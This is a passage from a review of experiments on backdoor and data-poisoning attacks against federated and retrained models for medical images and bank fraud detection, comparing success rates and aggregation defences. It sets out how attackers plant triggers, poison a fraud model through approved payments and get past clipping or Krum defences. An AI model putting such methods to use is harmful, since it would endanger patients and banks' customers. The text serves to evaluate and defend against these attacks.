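One experiment by Fime and colleagues did plant a backdoor. They compared ordinary federated averaging with three variants. FedProx discourages local updates that move far from the shared model. FedBN lets each participant keep its own normalization layers, which adjust the scale of values inside the network, and FedPer lets each keep its own final layer. The ranges in the table cover three attack settings that the researchers label weak, medium and strong.

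| Images | Method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Averaging | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Organs | FedProx | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| Organs | FedBN | 72.9% | 44.7–45.3% | 47.9–59.2% |
| Organs | FedPer | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |
| Colorectal tissue | Averaging | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Colorectal tissue | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
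| Colorectal tissue | FedBN | 72.9% | 37.3–41.5% | 49.1–65.8% |
| Colorectal tissue | FedPer | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
| Kidney cells | Averaging | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–99.98% |
| Kidney cells | FedBN | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97.0–99.7% |
| Kidney cells | FedPer | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

Attack success rates were high under ordinary averaging, but on colorectal tissue the model's clean accuracy fell from 84.7% to 18.7%. No hospital would release a model that performs so badly. By the usual definition it is degraded rather than backdoored, because a backdoored model stays accurate on clean inputs.

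The kidney results suggest the same thing. Averaging and FedPer both ended at 32.07% accuracy and 100% attack success in all three attack settings. Two different training methods are very unlikely to produce identical figures to the second decimal unless both models assigned every image to the attacker's class. In that case, 32.07% would be the share of test images that really belong to that class.

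FedPer's 100% is hard to interpret for another reason. The image-reading part never changed and each participant kept its own final layer, so a corrupted participant had almost no way to affect the others. The figure may describe the corrupted participant's own copy of the model. FedPer's 9% to 11% on colorectal tissue may include few or no successful attacks, since any imperfect model puts some images in the attacker's class by mistake. Fime and colleagues do not report how often an uncorrupted model makes that mistake.

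The FedProx result on colorectal tissue is more worrying than any of the rates near 100%. The attack caused the model to assign about half of the triggered images to the attacker's class without reducing clean accuracy, so a developer would have seen no sign of trouble. The paper does not report how many of the five participants were dishonest in this experiment or what share of their data they poisoned, so a consortium cannot use it to judge how much harm a single dishonest member could do.

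The errors also differ in their clinical consequences. Confusing tumour with healthy tissue in a colorectal sample could lead to a missed cancer. Any radiologist would recognize the error if a model mistook the left lung for the spleen on a CT scan, and misnaming a type of kidney cell is only indirectly related to a diagnosis.

### Does it help to train only the final layer?

In a master's thesis at the Polytechnic of Turin, *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, Coduri (2025) found that training only the last part of a network largely prevented a backdoor. This appears to contradict Fime and colleagues, who trained only the final layer and still recorded attack success rates near 100%.

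Coduri used 7,023 public brain MRI images, each showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. The attacker poisoned 571 of the 5,712 training images, or 10%, and wanted the model to answer "no tumour" whenever an image contained a small mark, which would give a patient with a brain tumour a false all-clear. The thesis compares two networks already trained on everyday photographs, the large VGG-16 and the small MobileNetV2.

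| Layers trained | Network | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | VGG-16 | 98.0% | 80.2% | 99.9% |
| All | MobileNetV2 | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Last part only | VGG-16 | 94.5% | 89.2% | 9.3% |
| Last part only | MobileNetV2 | 81.4% | 78.6% | 30.7% |

Coduri explains the difference by what each part of a network does. The early layers detect shapes and textures, and the last part uses them to classify the image. If the early layers cannot change, the network cannot learn to detect the mark, and the last part receives little information about it.

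These figures come from pooled training, so they don't measure how well the attack works in federated training. Coduri also ran federated experiments with four participants and 20 rounds, in which one to four participants each poisoned 30%, 60% or 90% of their images. When all participants had a similar mix of images, with one participant corrupted and only the last part of the model trained, the attack succeeded 8% to 18% of the time against VGG-16 and 20% to 32% against MobileNetV2.

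As the attacker's share of the data grew, the success rate rose and clean accuracy fell. When all four participants poisoned 90% of their images, the success rate reached 100% and accuracy dropped to 30.9%. Images without a tumour made up the same share of the test set (405 of 1,311), so the model was classifying every image as tumour-free.

This removes much of the conflict. In the experiment by Fime and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in five of the twelve combinations. In three of them clean accuracy collapsed, as it did in the thesis when the attacker controlled most of the data. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that enough poisoning can make a final layer give the attacker's answer, but that the layer then loses nearly everything else it had learned.

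The FedProx and FedBN results on kidney cells do not fit. There, success was close to 100% and clean accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of its level without the attack. Several differences between the designs could be responsible:

- CLIP learned from a far more varied collection of images than the networks in the thesis, so its fixed layers may already respond to the trigger. The final layer would then only have to connect that response to the attacker's class.
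- Each participant passed through its data five times per round for 50 rounds, compared with once per round for 20 rounds in the thesis.
- More participants may have been corrupted, or a larger share of their data.
- Even without an attack, these kidney models were wrong on more than half of the images, so the attacker had less correct behaviour to overcome.

The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment that trained both kinds of network on the same images, with the same trigger and the same number of corrupted participants, could. Fime and colleagues trained all of CLIP's layers in one further test but measured only its response to adversarial examples.

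In the thesis, VGG-16 resisted the trigger better than MobileNetV2, even though its last part has three layers with about 119.6 million adjustable parameters and MobileNetV2's has a single layer with 5,124. This is surprising because the thesis's explanation might suggest that a last part with more adjustable parameters would learn a trigger more easily. Part of the difference is probably ordinary error. The MobileNetV2 model classified 278 of 906 tumours as healthy when the trigger was present, but it also misclassified 281 of the 1,311 test images without the trigger.

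Training only the last part of the model therefore gives partial protection at best, and it also reduces accuracy. In the federated runs without an attack, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 86.0% for VGG-16 and from 98.0% to 74.1% for MobileNetV2. The extra errors would affect patients even if no one attacked the model.

### How much averaging dilutes poisoned images

The thesis also offers evidence on Abtahi and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough in a federation. When Coduri trained all the layers on pooled data, 571 poisoned images produced success rates of about 99%. In the federation, a single corrupted participant with a quarter of the images did much less damage.

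| Poisoned images | Share of all training images | Success, VGG-16 | Success, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 7.5% | 34% | 59% |
| 684 | 15% | 44% | 69% |
| 1,026 | 22.5% | 29% | 41% |

When one participant held 1,026 poisoned images, they had less effect than 571 in a common pool. The gap is large, though the comparison is inexact because the federated runs used different training settings. The most heavily poisoned participant was also the least effective. Coduri suggests that its updates conflicted so strongly with those of honest participants that averaging partly cancelled them.

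When the participants had different mixes of tumours, the single corrupted participant held about 21% of the images, and the attack succeeded against VGG-16 only 18% to 19% of the time. When two of the four participants were corrupted and all four had similar mixes, the success rate rose to between 93% and 99.9%. This second setup assumes a much stronger attacker, one who controls half of the consortium rather than a single member.

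Even a success rate of 34% to 69% would be serious in a hospital. With 342 poisoned images, MobileNetV2 lost only about 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy and gave a false all-clear for 59% of the tumour images that carried the mark. The attacker in these runs could corrupt only data, which was much less effective than the other method in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The figures in the table therefore probably understate what an intruder on a hospital's training server could achieve.

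### Poisoning that makes a model worse for everyone

Some experiments on federated medical imaging measure general damage to the model, not an attack success rate. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2025) covers chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, lymph-node tissue and skin lesions. The attack was designed to do as much damage as possible with small changes to the training images, and it resulted in "44.49% less test accuracy", a loss large enough to stand out in ordinary validation.

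Damage is harder to recognize when the model produces an image instead of a label. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns an MRI scan of the head into a synthetic CT scan. Doctors can use the synthetic scan to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to radiation from a real CT. The dataset covered 102 patients at five centres. Four centres trained the model, and the fifth was used only for testing.

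Raggio and colleagues added random noise to the training images of one centre at a time, replacing 10%, 50% or 100% of the original signal. At high noise levels, ordinary averaging of the centres' updates left the shared model useless. Taking the median instead brought performance close to normal in most cases, but it helped less consistently at low noise levels. Raggio and colleagues point out that a little added noise may look like the normal differences between centres, which used different scanners and settings.

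In a synthetic CT, the brightness of each point represents the density of the tissue, and the planning software uses it to calculate the radiation dose. A slight distortion could change the dose while the image still looks like a normal head. A synthetic CT cannot be scored as simply right or wrong. Raggio and colleagues measured errors in the images, but those errors do not translate directly into harm to the patient.

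### What the test data leave out

The images in most of these experiments are much simpler than those in a hospital. Darzi and colleagues used pictures of about 100 by 100 pixels, whereas the original scans from one centre in the synthetic CT study had 226 to 357 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels. A radiologist also reads a scan alongside earlier scans and the patient's history, which these models don't receive. It is unclear whether these differences make the experiments too pessimistic or too optimistic, because larger and more varied input leaves more places for a trigger but also gives a model more genuine evidence of disease.

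The hospitals are mostly simulated too. Coduri and Fime and colleagues divided public datasets among simulated hospitals. They could make the mix of diseases uneven, but a random division does not reproduce differences in scanners, staff or labelling. Raggio and colleagues used data from real centres, but the four that trained the model had only 14 to 29 patients each.

Test images can also resemble the training images too closely. Coduri found that randomly shifting and rotating the training images, which normally improves a network's performance on new cases, slightly lowered accuracy on the test set. He attributes this to the similarity between the two sets, which lets a network score well by memorizing the training images. High clean accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that the model would be good enough for a hospital to adopt.

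The mix of cases is just as unrealistic. In the brain MRI test set, 69% of the images show a tumour. With an attack success rate of 98.9%, a thousand such scans carrying the trigger would produce about 680 false all-clears. If only one scan in 50 showed a tumour, as might happen where doctors order scans for headaches, there would be about 20.

None of these experiments followed patients to test whether a wrong output changed their treatment. The intensive-care studies come closest to measuring a clinical outcome, because their labels record actual deaths. But those outcomes had already occurred under ordinary care, so the records cannot show whether a false prediction would have changed what the doctors did.

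## Laboratory experiments on financial models

Most of the clinical experiments attacked models that analyze images, but banks and lenders work mainly with tables, in which each row is a payment or a loan application and each column holds one fact about it. The table format limits what an attacker can change and makes some familiar measures of success misleading.

### How financial records differ from scans

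A table mixes numbers, such as an amount, with categories, such as a country. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can only switch a card's brand outright, for example from Visa to Mastercard. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) add that neighbouring columns have no spatial relation, and that a few columns may affect the model's decision far more than the rest.

Frauds are also rare. In a commonly used public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. Researchers therefore often prefer PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments. Random guessing scores roughly the share of frauds, which is 0.0017 in this dataset.

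Fraud models usually score a payment in the context of the customer's other payments. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) computed 174 features from eight recorded facts about each bank transfer, and many of these features drew on the customer's history. One feature counts the customer's transfers to the same account in the past 24 hours, and another records whether the recipient is new. A fraudster can influence these features only through the transfers he makes.

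Other fields are out of his reach altogether. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, point out that a borrower can misstate his income but cannot edit the records of a credit bureau. Some fields also have to agree with each other. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

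A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If someone changes the amount to $9,000 but not the instalment, the figures no longer match, and a simple check can reject the application before it reaches the model.

### Stealing from a model that keeps learning

Paladini and colleagues studied how a fraudster could exploit regular retraining. A bank updates its fraud model on recent payments, so a fraudulent payment that the model approved can enter the next training set labelled as legitimate. The fraudster can therefore poison the model without access to the bank's computers or control of the labels.

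The researchers used two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank. One covers December 2012 to September 2013 and has about 584,000 legitimate transfers. The other covers October 2014 to February 2015 and has about 471,000. There were too few real frauds, so they added synthetic ones until frauds made up about 1% of each set. At most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the later set were real.

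In each simulation, a fraudster attacked 30 customers over two months while the bank retrained its model every one or two weeks. He could see the victims' past transfers and make new ones in their names. Once the model flagged one of his transfers, the bank froze that victim's account. The team tested three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge of the detector, the fraudster had only the victims' past transfers and a set of earlier transfers from the same bank.
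- With partial knowledge, he also knew which features the detector used and when the bank retrained it.
- With full knowledge, he had an exact copy of the detector.

The table gives the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, across three strategies ranging from cautious to greedy. The bank retrained every two weeks in these runs. The last model in the table combines a random forest with a network that looks for anomalies.

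| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest with anomaly network | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

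Against a fraudster with no knowledge, a bank using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost about a fifth as much as one using logistic regression or a support vector machine. Partial knowledge did not consistently help the fraudster. The bank never caught a fraudster with full knowledge, because he submitted only transfers he knew would pass. Paladini and colleagues consider that case hardly achievable in reality and include it as an upper limit on the damage.

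A bank that reports only the share of victims protected, or the delay in detecting fraud, could rate two attacks as equally serious even when one steals much more money. In two of the runs with no knowledge, XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) protected 71% of victims and took about ten days to detect a fraud in each, but the greedy strategy stole €264,530 and the medium one €148,696. Banks recover less than 25% of what they lose, according to a 2019 survey by the consultancy KPMG that the paper cites.

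It is less clear how much of the loss came from poisoning. When the fraudster had no or partial knowledge, his approved frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions, yet his takings grew by 21% to 128% a week. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to the detector adapting to his behaviour. But he also raised the amounts deliberately, and each approved fraud became part of the victim's history, which would make the next one look more normal even if the bank never retrained the detector. The study has no comparison with a detector that is never retrained. The best sign that retraining contributed is that, when the fraudster had full knowledge, weekly retraining raised the neural network's losses from €461,000–€555,000 to €729,000–€914,000. The other detectors showed no such increase.

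### What the countermeasure achieved

The bank countered the attack by simulating it. It copied random legitimate transfers, changed details that a thief could not easily imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, and kept the copies that the current model failed to flag. It then retrained the model with these copies labelled as frauds.

XGBoost benefited most, with the fraudster stealing nothing in four of the six combinations of strategy and limited knowledge. The combined model benefited least, and in one case its losses rose by 32%. Two standard defences brought no consistent improvement. One removes unusual records from the training data, which fails here because the fraudster's transfers resemble the victim's own.

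The countermeasure increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. If a model wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 legitimate transfers, an 83% increase means about 9,150 false alarms instead of 5,000. The results may also overstate how well the countermeasure works, because the same team designed both it and the attack, and the fraudster practised on data from the target bank.

The experiment shows that an outsider can poison an honest bank's training data simply by making payments. This is relevant to triggered backdoors and federated training, although the experiment involved neither. If the bank belonged to a federation, its updates could spread the fault to the other members, and vetting members would not help because none of them did anything wrong. Averaging would dilute the fault, but the experiment did not measure how much would remain.

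### Backdoors in tables

Tajalli and colleagues did use a trigger. They tested their attack on five public datasets, including the card payments described above and records of a bank's marketing campaign. In the main experiments, the attacker had access to all the training data and could alter and relabel part of it. The models were XGBoost and three neural networks designed for tabular data. The table shows the results for card payments with 1% of the training data poisoned.

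| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Chosen output "legitimate": clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Chosen output "fraud": clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.87% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.86% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| SAINT | 99.94% | 99.95% | 99.87% | 99.95% | 99.90% |
| TabNet | 99.87% | 99.85% | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.71% |

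Those success rates are very weak evidence that the backdoor would help a fraudster, who wants the output "legitimate", because the paper's definition does not exclude payments that were already legitimate. If 170 of 100,000 triggered payments are frauds, a sound model that ignores the trigger, catches 80% of the frauds and raises no false alarms would call 99,830 + 34 = 99,864 payments legitimate, which is a "success rate" of 99.86% without any backdoor.

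Clean accuracy also cannot show whether the trigger lets a fraud through. Only the attack success rate on fraudulent payments could show that. With 5% of the data poisoned, TabNet had a clean accuracy of 99.83% and an attack success rate of 100%, exactly as expected of a model that approves every payment. Any bank that checked how many frauds such a model caught would notice the problem immediately.

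The rates for the output "fraud" are more informative, because a sound model flags very few payments. The backdoor clearly worked for this output, but it would block honest customers' payments rather than let fraudulent ones through, so it might be useful for sabotage but not for theft.

The marketing data are easier to interpret because the two classes are nearly equal in size. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the chosen output, and accuracy on clean data fell by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that backdoors work on tables that mix numbers and categories, though a wrong prediction about a marketing campaign costs a bank little.

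Results vary much more between models for Tabdoor, an older backdoor attack that changes only numerical columns. Tajalli and colleagues reran it, also with 2% of the data poisoned. On the marketing data, it succeeded 99% of the time against XGBoost, 78% against SAINT, 29% against FT-Transformer and 24% against TabNet. XGBoost, the most vulnerable model in this test, is commonly used for fraud detection. On census income data, Tabdoor succeeded less than 20% of the time against every model. A bank therefore cannot infer its own risk from a success rate measured on other data.

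Another test came closer to the position of a single participant by giving the attacker only 10% of the data. The success rate on card payments stayed above 99% for the output "fraud", but on the much smaller marketing set it fell to between 52% and 83%. These models were still trained on one pool of data, so averaging did not dilute the backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) states that training a backdoored model locally and submitting it in the ordinary way does not work in federated learning. That is too strong, because a quarter of the data was enough for partial success in Coduri's brain-scan experiments, but it is a reason to expect lower success rates than with pooled data.

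Tajalli and colleagues also trained models on the poisoned data with Google's commercial AutoML service. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning. So a bank that buys its training tools cannot assume that those tools will check its data.

Retraining sometimes weakened these backdoors. The researchers simulated drift in the census data and in a set of forest records, then fully retrained the models. The attack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% on TabNet but stayed at 99% and 92% on SAINT. Regular retraining, which the fraudster in Paladini and colleagues' study exploited, may therefore also remove a backdoor, but a bank could not rely on it for every model.

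### When the altered record must be a possible one

The card payments have another weakness as test data. To protect customers, the publishers replaced most columns with mathematical combinations of the original ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether a payment with given values in those columns could exist, or how a fraudster would make one.

*FraudBench* measures how much such questions matter, though it tests altered inputs to trained models rather than poisoning. Zeng, Bi and colleagues ran the same attack on neural networks under three sets of rules and counted only successes that were also valid records. They first let the attack change anything and discarded impossible records afterwards, then made it keep each record valid throughout, and finally also limited it to fields that a real attacker could change. The figures are averages over three runs.

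| Data | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Validity required during the attack | Only changeable fields as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The loan model looks almost invulnerable in the first column, but the second shows that this was only because the attack was bad at producing valid applications. A lender who relied on the first test would have adopted a model that could be fooled by more than 2,000 possible applications, out of a test set of roughly 27,000.

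For loans, the number of successes rose when the attacker could change fewer fields. This happened because the total number of changed predictions stayed almost the same, at about 2,830, but all of them were now valid instead of 73%. The limit did not hinder the attacker because the model relied heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves. For online payments, the model relied more on fields that the payment platform controls, and the number of successes dropped from 94 to four.

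The rules set for an attack can also make a model look worse than it is. On the simulated card payments, an attack that could change anything reduced the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005. When the attack had to produce valid records and could alter only changeable fields, the PR-AUC was 0.501. The ranking of models also depended on the rules. In one test on online payments, the neural network did best when the attack could produce impossible records, but XGBoost did best once the researchers had discarded those records.

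A backdoor trigger is useful to a fraudster only if he can put it into a payment that the bank's systems accept, so a success rate measured on impossible records may overstate the danger. But simply discarding those records could make the danger look far too small, as it did for loans.

The reassuring result for online payments does not carry over to backdoors. A platform can prevent customers from changing the fields its model relies on, but a backdoor can make the model react to a field it previously ignored, including one the fraudster fills in. A dishonest bank also controls every field in its own training records, even those its accomplice could never change in a live payment.

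Zeng, Bi and colleagues found that training on attacked examples was the best defence they tried for the neural network on all three datasets in the table. Paladini and colleagues had found almost no benefit from a standard version of this defence. The findings are compatible because the *FraudBench* models were trained and tested on the same family of attacks, while the bank's model was tested on a kind that was not in its training data. Defenders against backdoors also usually lack examples of the attack they will face.

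### Credit scoring with divided records

In vertical federated learning, a lender might know which customers repaid their loans, while a retailer knows what the same customers bought. In a summary table, the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* cites two papers on vertical federated learning and one on the ordinary horizontal form to support its claim about backdoors in credit approval and fraud screening.

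That entry is weak evidence about credit models. It gives no dataset, success rate or number of participants for the three papers. The survey also accepted studies of attacks "applicable to financial AI tasks", which could include experiments on photographs. The link to credit approval may therefore be an inference made in the survey and should not count as an experimental result.

Dividing the records would change the attack in two ways. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that most participants in this form of training have no access to the labels, so a dishonest retailer could not relabel defaulters as reliable borrowers. But the lender needs the retailer's data each time it scores an applicant, so the retailer could insert a trigger into live cases for as long as the system ran.

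### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that combines federated training, a backdoor and real transactions, which is the main gap in the evidence on finance. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) compares three federated attacks from 2022, which used text, images or both. The nearest match is DBA, a 2020 study of backdoors that several participants plant together. According to Tajalli and colleagues, it used a dataset of loans. Loan decisions differ from payment monitoring because a lender decides on an application once, whereas a payment model compares each transfer with the customer's earlier ones. None of the experiments described here attacked a model that detects money laundering.

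To close the gap, researchers would need payment data from several real banks and an attack limited to payments that a customer could make. They would have to report the success rate on frauds alone, and the money lost compared with a model without a backdoor. They would also need many frauds. *FraudBench* used a tenth of the public card payments and kept a fifth of those for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. One more missed fraud would change the success rate by about ten percentage points.

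## Benchmarks of whether backdoors survive realistic federated training

Most of the experiments on clinical and financial models left out the step that averages participants' updates. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a backdoor survives averaging, especially when the coordinator shrinks or rejects updates that look odd. Nearly all their tests use photographs, handwriting or short texts, not patient or payment records.

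### The sceptical case

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) argued that an attacker needs many dishonest participants to succeed. They trained a model to read digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 people selected for each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which pull the model back towards the right answer.

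One dishonest participant took part in every round when 3.3% of participants (about 110) were dishonest, and in every tenth round when 0.33% were. The attack weakened as the share fell below 1%. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. Limiting each update to a size of 3 blocked even the stronger attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

The same defence did less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and cut backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16% with a size limit and a little random noise. On Reddit comments, a size limit still left backdoor accuracy between 60% and 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

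Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that many studies let the attacker control a quarter of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. They considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who corrupts only data, and 0.01% for one who controls the updates. Within those limits, and with plain averaging, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when the attacker corrupted data and to 82.9% when the attacker controlled updates. With simple defences, including a limit on the size of updates, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of three datasets.

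These experiments measured general loss of accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. For banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied honest institutions whose customers or patients supply bad data, and reported that such attacks were completely ineffective. They did not test a dishonest institution, or one whose training server an intruder controls. They judged that threat impractical because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain the software, and an intruder would have to stay in the system for a long time. Those are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't affect how well an attack would work.

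### One dishonest member among 5, 50 and 10,000

The main results in both sceptical papers come from large populations of devices, where random selection provides much of the protection. In most rounds, the coordinator selects no compromised device. A federation of five to fifty hospitals or banks lacks this protection because every member joins every round.

The table compares one dishonest member in three federations that train for 300 rounds. All members hold equal numbers of records, and the coordinator of the largest federation selects 100 members per round.

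| Members | Weight in a round it joins | Rounds joined | Average weight over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 300 | 20% |
| 50 | 2% | 300 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 3 | 0.01% |

On average, the hospital in a group of five has 2,000 times the phone's influence. The phone takes part in about one training round in a hundred, so honest updates can undo its effect in between.

Sceptics consider it realistic for at most 0.1% or 0.01% of members to be dishonest. A federation with one dishonest member meets those limits only if it has at least 1,000 or 10,000 members, respectively. In a consortium of fifty, one dishonest member is 2% of the total, which is also above the 1% below which the attack by Sun and colleagues weakened.

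### Three defences during training

The earlier five-hospital example shows how the common defences work. For one parameter, four hospitals return 0.40 and the fifth returns 0.90, so the plain average is 0.50.

To limit the size of each update, the coordinator first subtracts the old shared model from each returned model to get the update, Δ. It then computes the update's size, ‖Δ‖, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all parameters. If the size exceeds a limit M, the coordinator multiplies every change by M/‖Δ‖. With a limit of 3, for example, an update of size 6 shrinks by half. The coordinator then averages the updates as usual.

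The protection depends on the number of participants. With a limit of 3 on the size of each update and 30 equal participants, one participant can move the shared model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. With five hospitals, one hospital could move it by 3/5 = 0.6, and the coordinator would have to lower the limit to 0.5 to get back to 0.1. If honest hospitals' updates were about as large as those in the digit experiment, that limit would probably shrink many of them too.

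To take the median, the coordinator sorts the values returned for each parameter and uses the middle one. Here the values are 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90, so the result is 0.40 and the fifth hospital has no effect.

The coordinator scores each update by its average distance from the others, then drops the most distant updates or gives them less weight. On this parameter, the fifth hospital scores 0.50, while each of the others scores (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.50)/4 = 0.125. Krum, a well-known version, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Krum assumes more than 2m + 2 participants when m are dishonest, so a federation needs at least five members to tolerate one dishonest member.

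The median and the distance score require the coordinator to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. They also remove the fifth hospital's influence whether it is dishonest or just treats older patients.

### BackFed

By 2025 researchers had tested dozens of attacks and defences, but under such different conditions that the results were hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides common software for 14 attacks and 17 defences and reports reruns of a selection of them. The attacker controlled 10% of the participants, including their data and training. The attack began once the model had finished learning its ordinary task and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The coordinator could inspect each update but held no clean data.

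In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 participants were dishonest and the coordinator selected ten participants per round, so on average one update in ten came from a dishonest participant. The proportion is roughly the same in a consortium of ten hospitals with one dishonest member, although in the experiment the dishonest participants varied from round to round.

The table shows attack success rates for a simple trigger. In the repeated attack, dishonest participants corrupt their training whenever the coordinator selects them. In the one-round attack, they all take part once and send greatly enlarged updates. The last column gives accuracy on handwriting without an attack.

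| Aggregation rule | Repeated, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, handwriting | One round, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 65.2% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Size limit | 48.9% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

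The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The robust learning rate adjusts or reverses the change in a parameter depending on how much participants agree on its direction.

The size limit stopped the one-round attack completely but made little difference to the repeated one, which is the greater worry for a consortium. Dao and colleagues explain that the repeated attack's updates differ only subtly from honest ones. This attack was more successful under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging. The robust learning rate has excellent results in the other columns, but the last column shows that the model was right only 28% of the time, which is too low for anyone to use it.

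Krum did best against the repeated attack, but it reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. When the trigger was a rare kind of natural input, however, the attack on the handwriting model succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum and 91.6% under plain averaging. This is particularly relevant to hospitals, because such a trigger is more like an unusual feature of patients than a mark added to a scan.

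Attackers who know the defence do better. Fenaux and colleagues overcame each of 13 existing defences in a federation of 20 participants, of whom one to four were dishonest.

BackFed also exposed weaknesses in the attacks. The published code for the A3FL attack used pixel values that no real picture could have, and the attack became much less effective once Dao and colleagues corrected this. Another team had trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. DBA, which uses several participants and which its inventors tried on loan data, succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on handwriting. Its inventors had assumed that the dishonest participants always take part in the same rounds, which is unlikely among phones. Members of a bank consortium do take part together, so the low figures should not reassure banks much, although the attack would still need several dishonest members.

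The strongest attack, IBA, succeeded at least 60% of the time against every aggregation rule tested. However, Dao and colleagues observed success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 for attacks of this type before any poisoning. Part of the success therefore comes from adversarial examples rather than a backdoor.

BackFed shows that several popular defences fail under common test conditions, but its percentages do not predict results in a hospital. It includes no medical records, scans or financial time series, and it warns that its artificial division of the data may not match the differences between real institutions.

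### Honest hospitals that look like outliers

Defences that reject unusual updates also reject honest ones. On the handwriting data, which BackFed divides by writer, a detector called FLAME wrongly flagged 39% of updates in rounds where every participant was honest. At that rate, a consortium of ten honest hospitals would lose about four updates each round. Another detector had no false alarms, but only because the researchers gave it the number of dishonest updates, so it removed none when that number was zero.

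In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two groups using more information. They divided 6,983 brain images, showing four stages of dementia, among ten simulated hospitals. Their system scores each update on six measures, including its size, direction, similarity to the other updates and contribution to the model's accuracy on a small test set. They tested it against attacks meant to damage the model in general, not against backdoors.

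The team ran 122 additional experiments for reviewers and measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of dishonest participants caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%. When three of the ten hospitals were dishonest, the score rose from 13% for updates of normal size to 64% for updates enlarged a hundredfold. A consortium should worry most about a single dishonest member among ten. When one hospital reversed the direction of its updates without changing their size, the detector never caught it, scoring 0% in all three runs.

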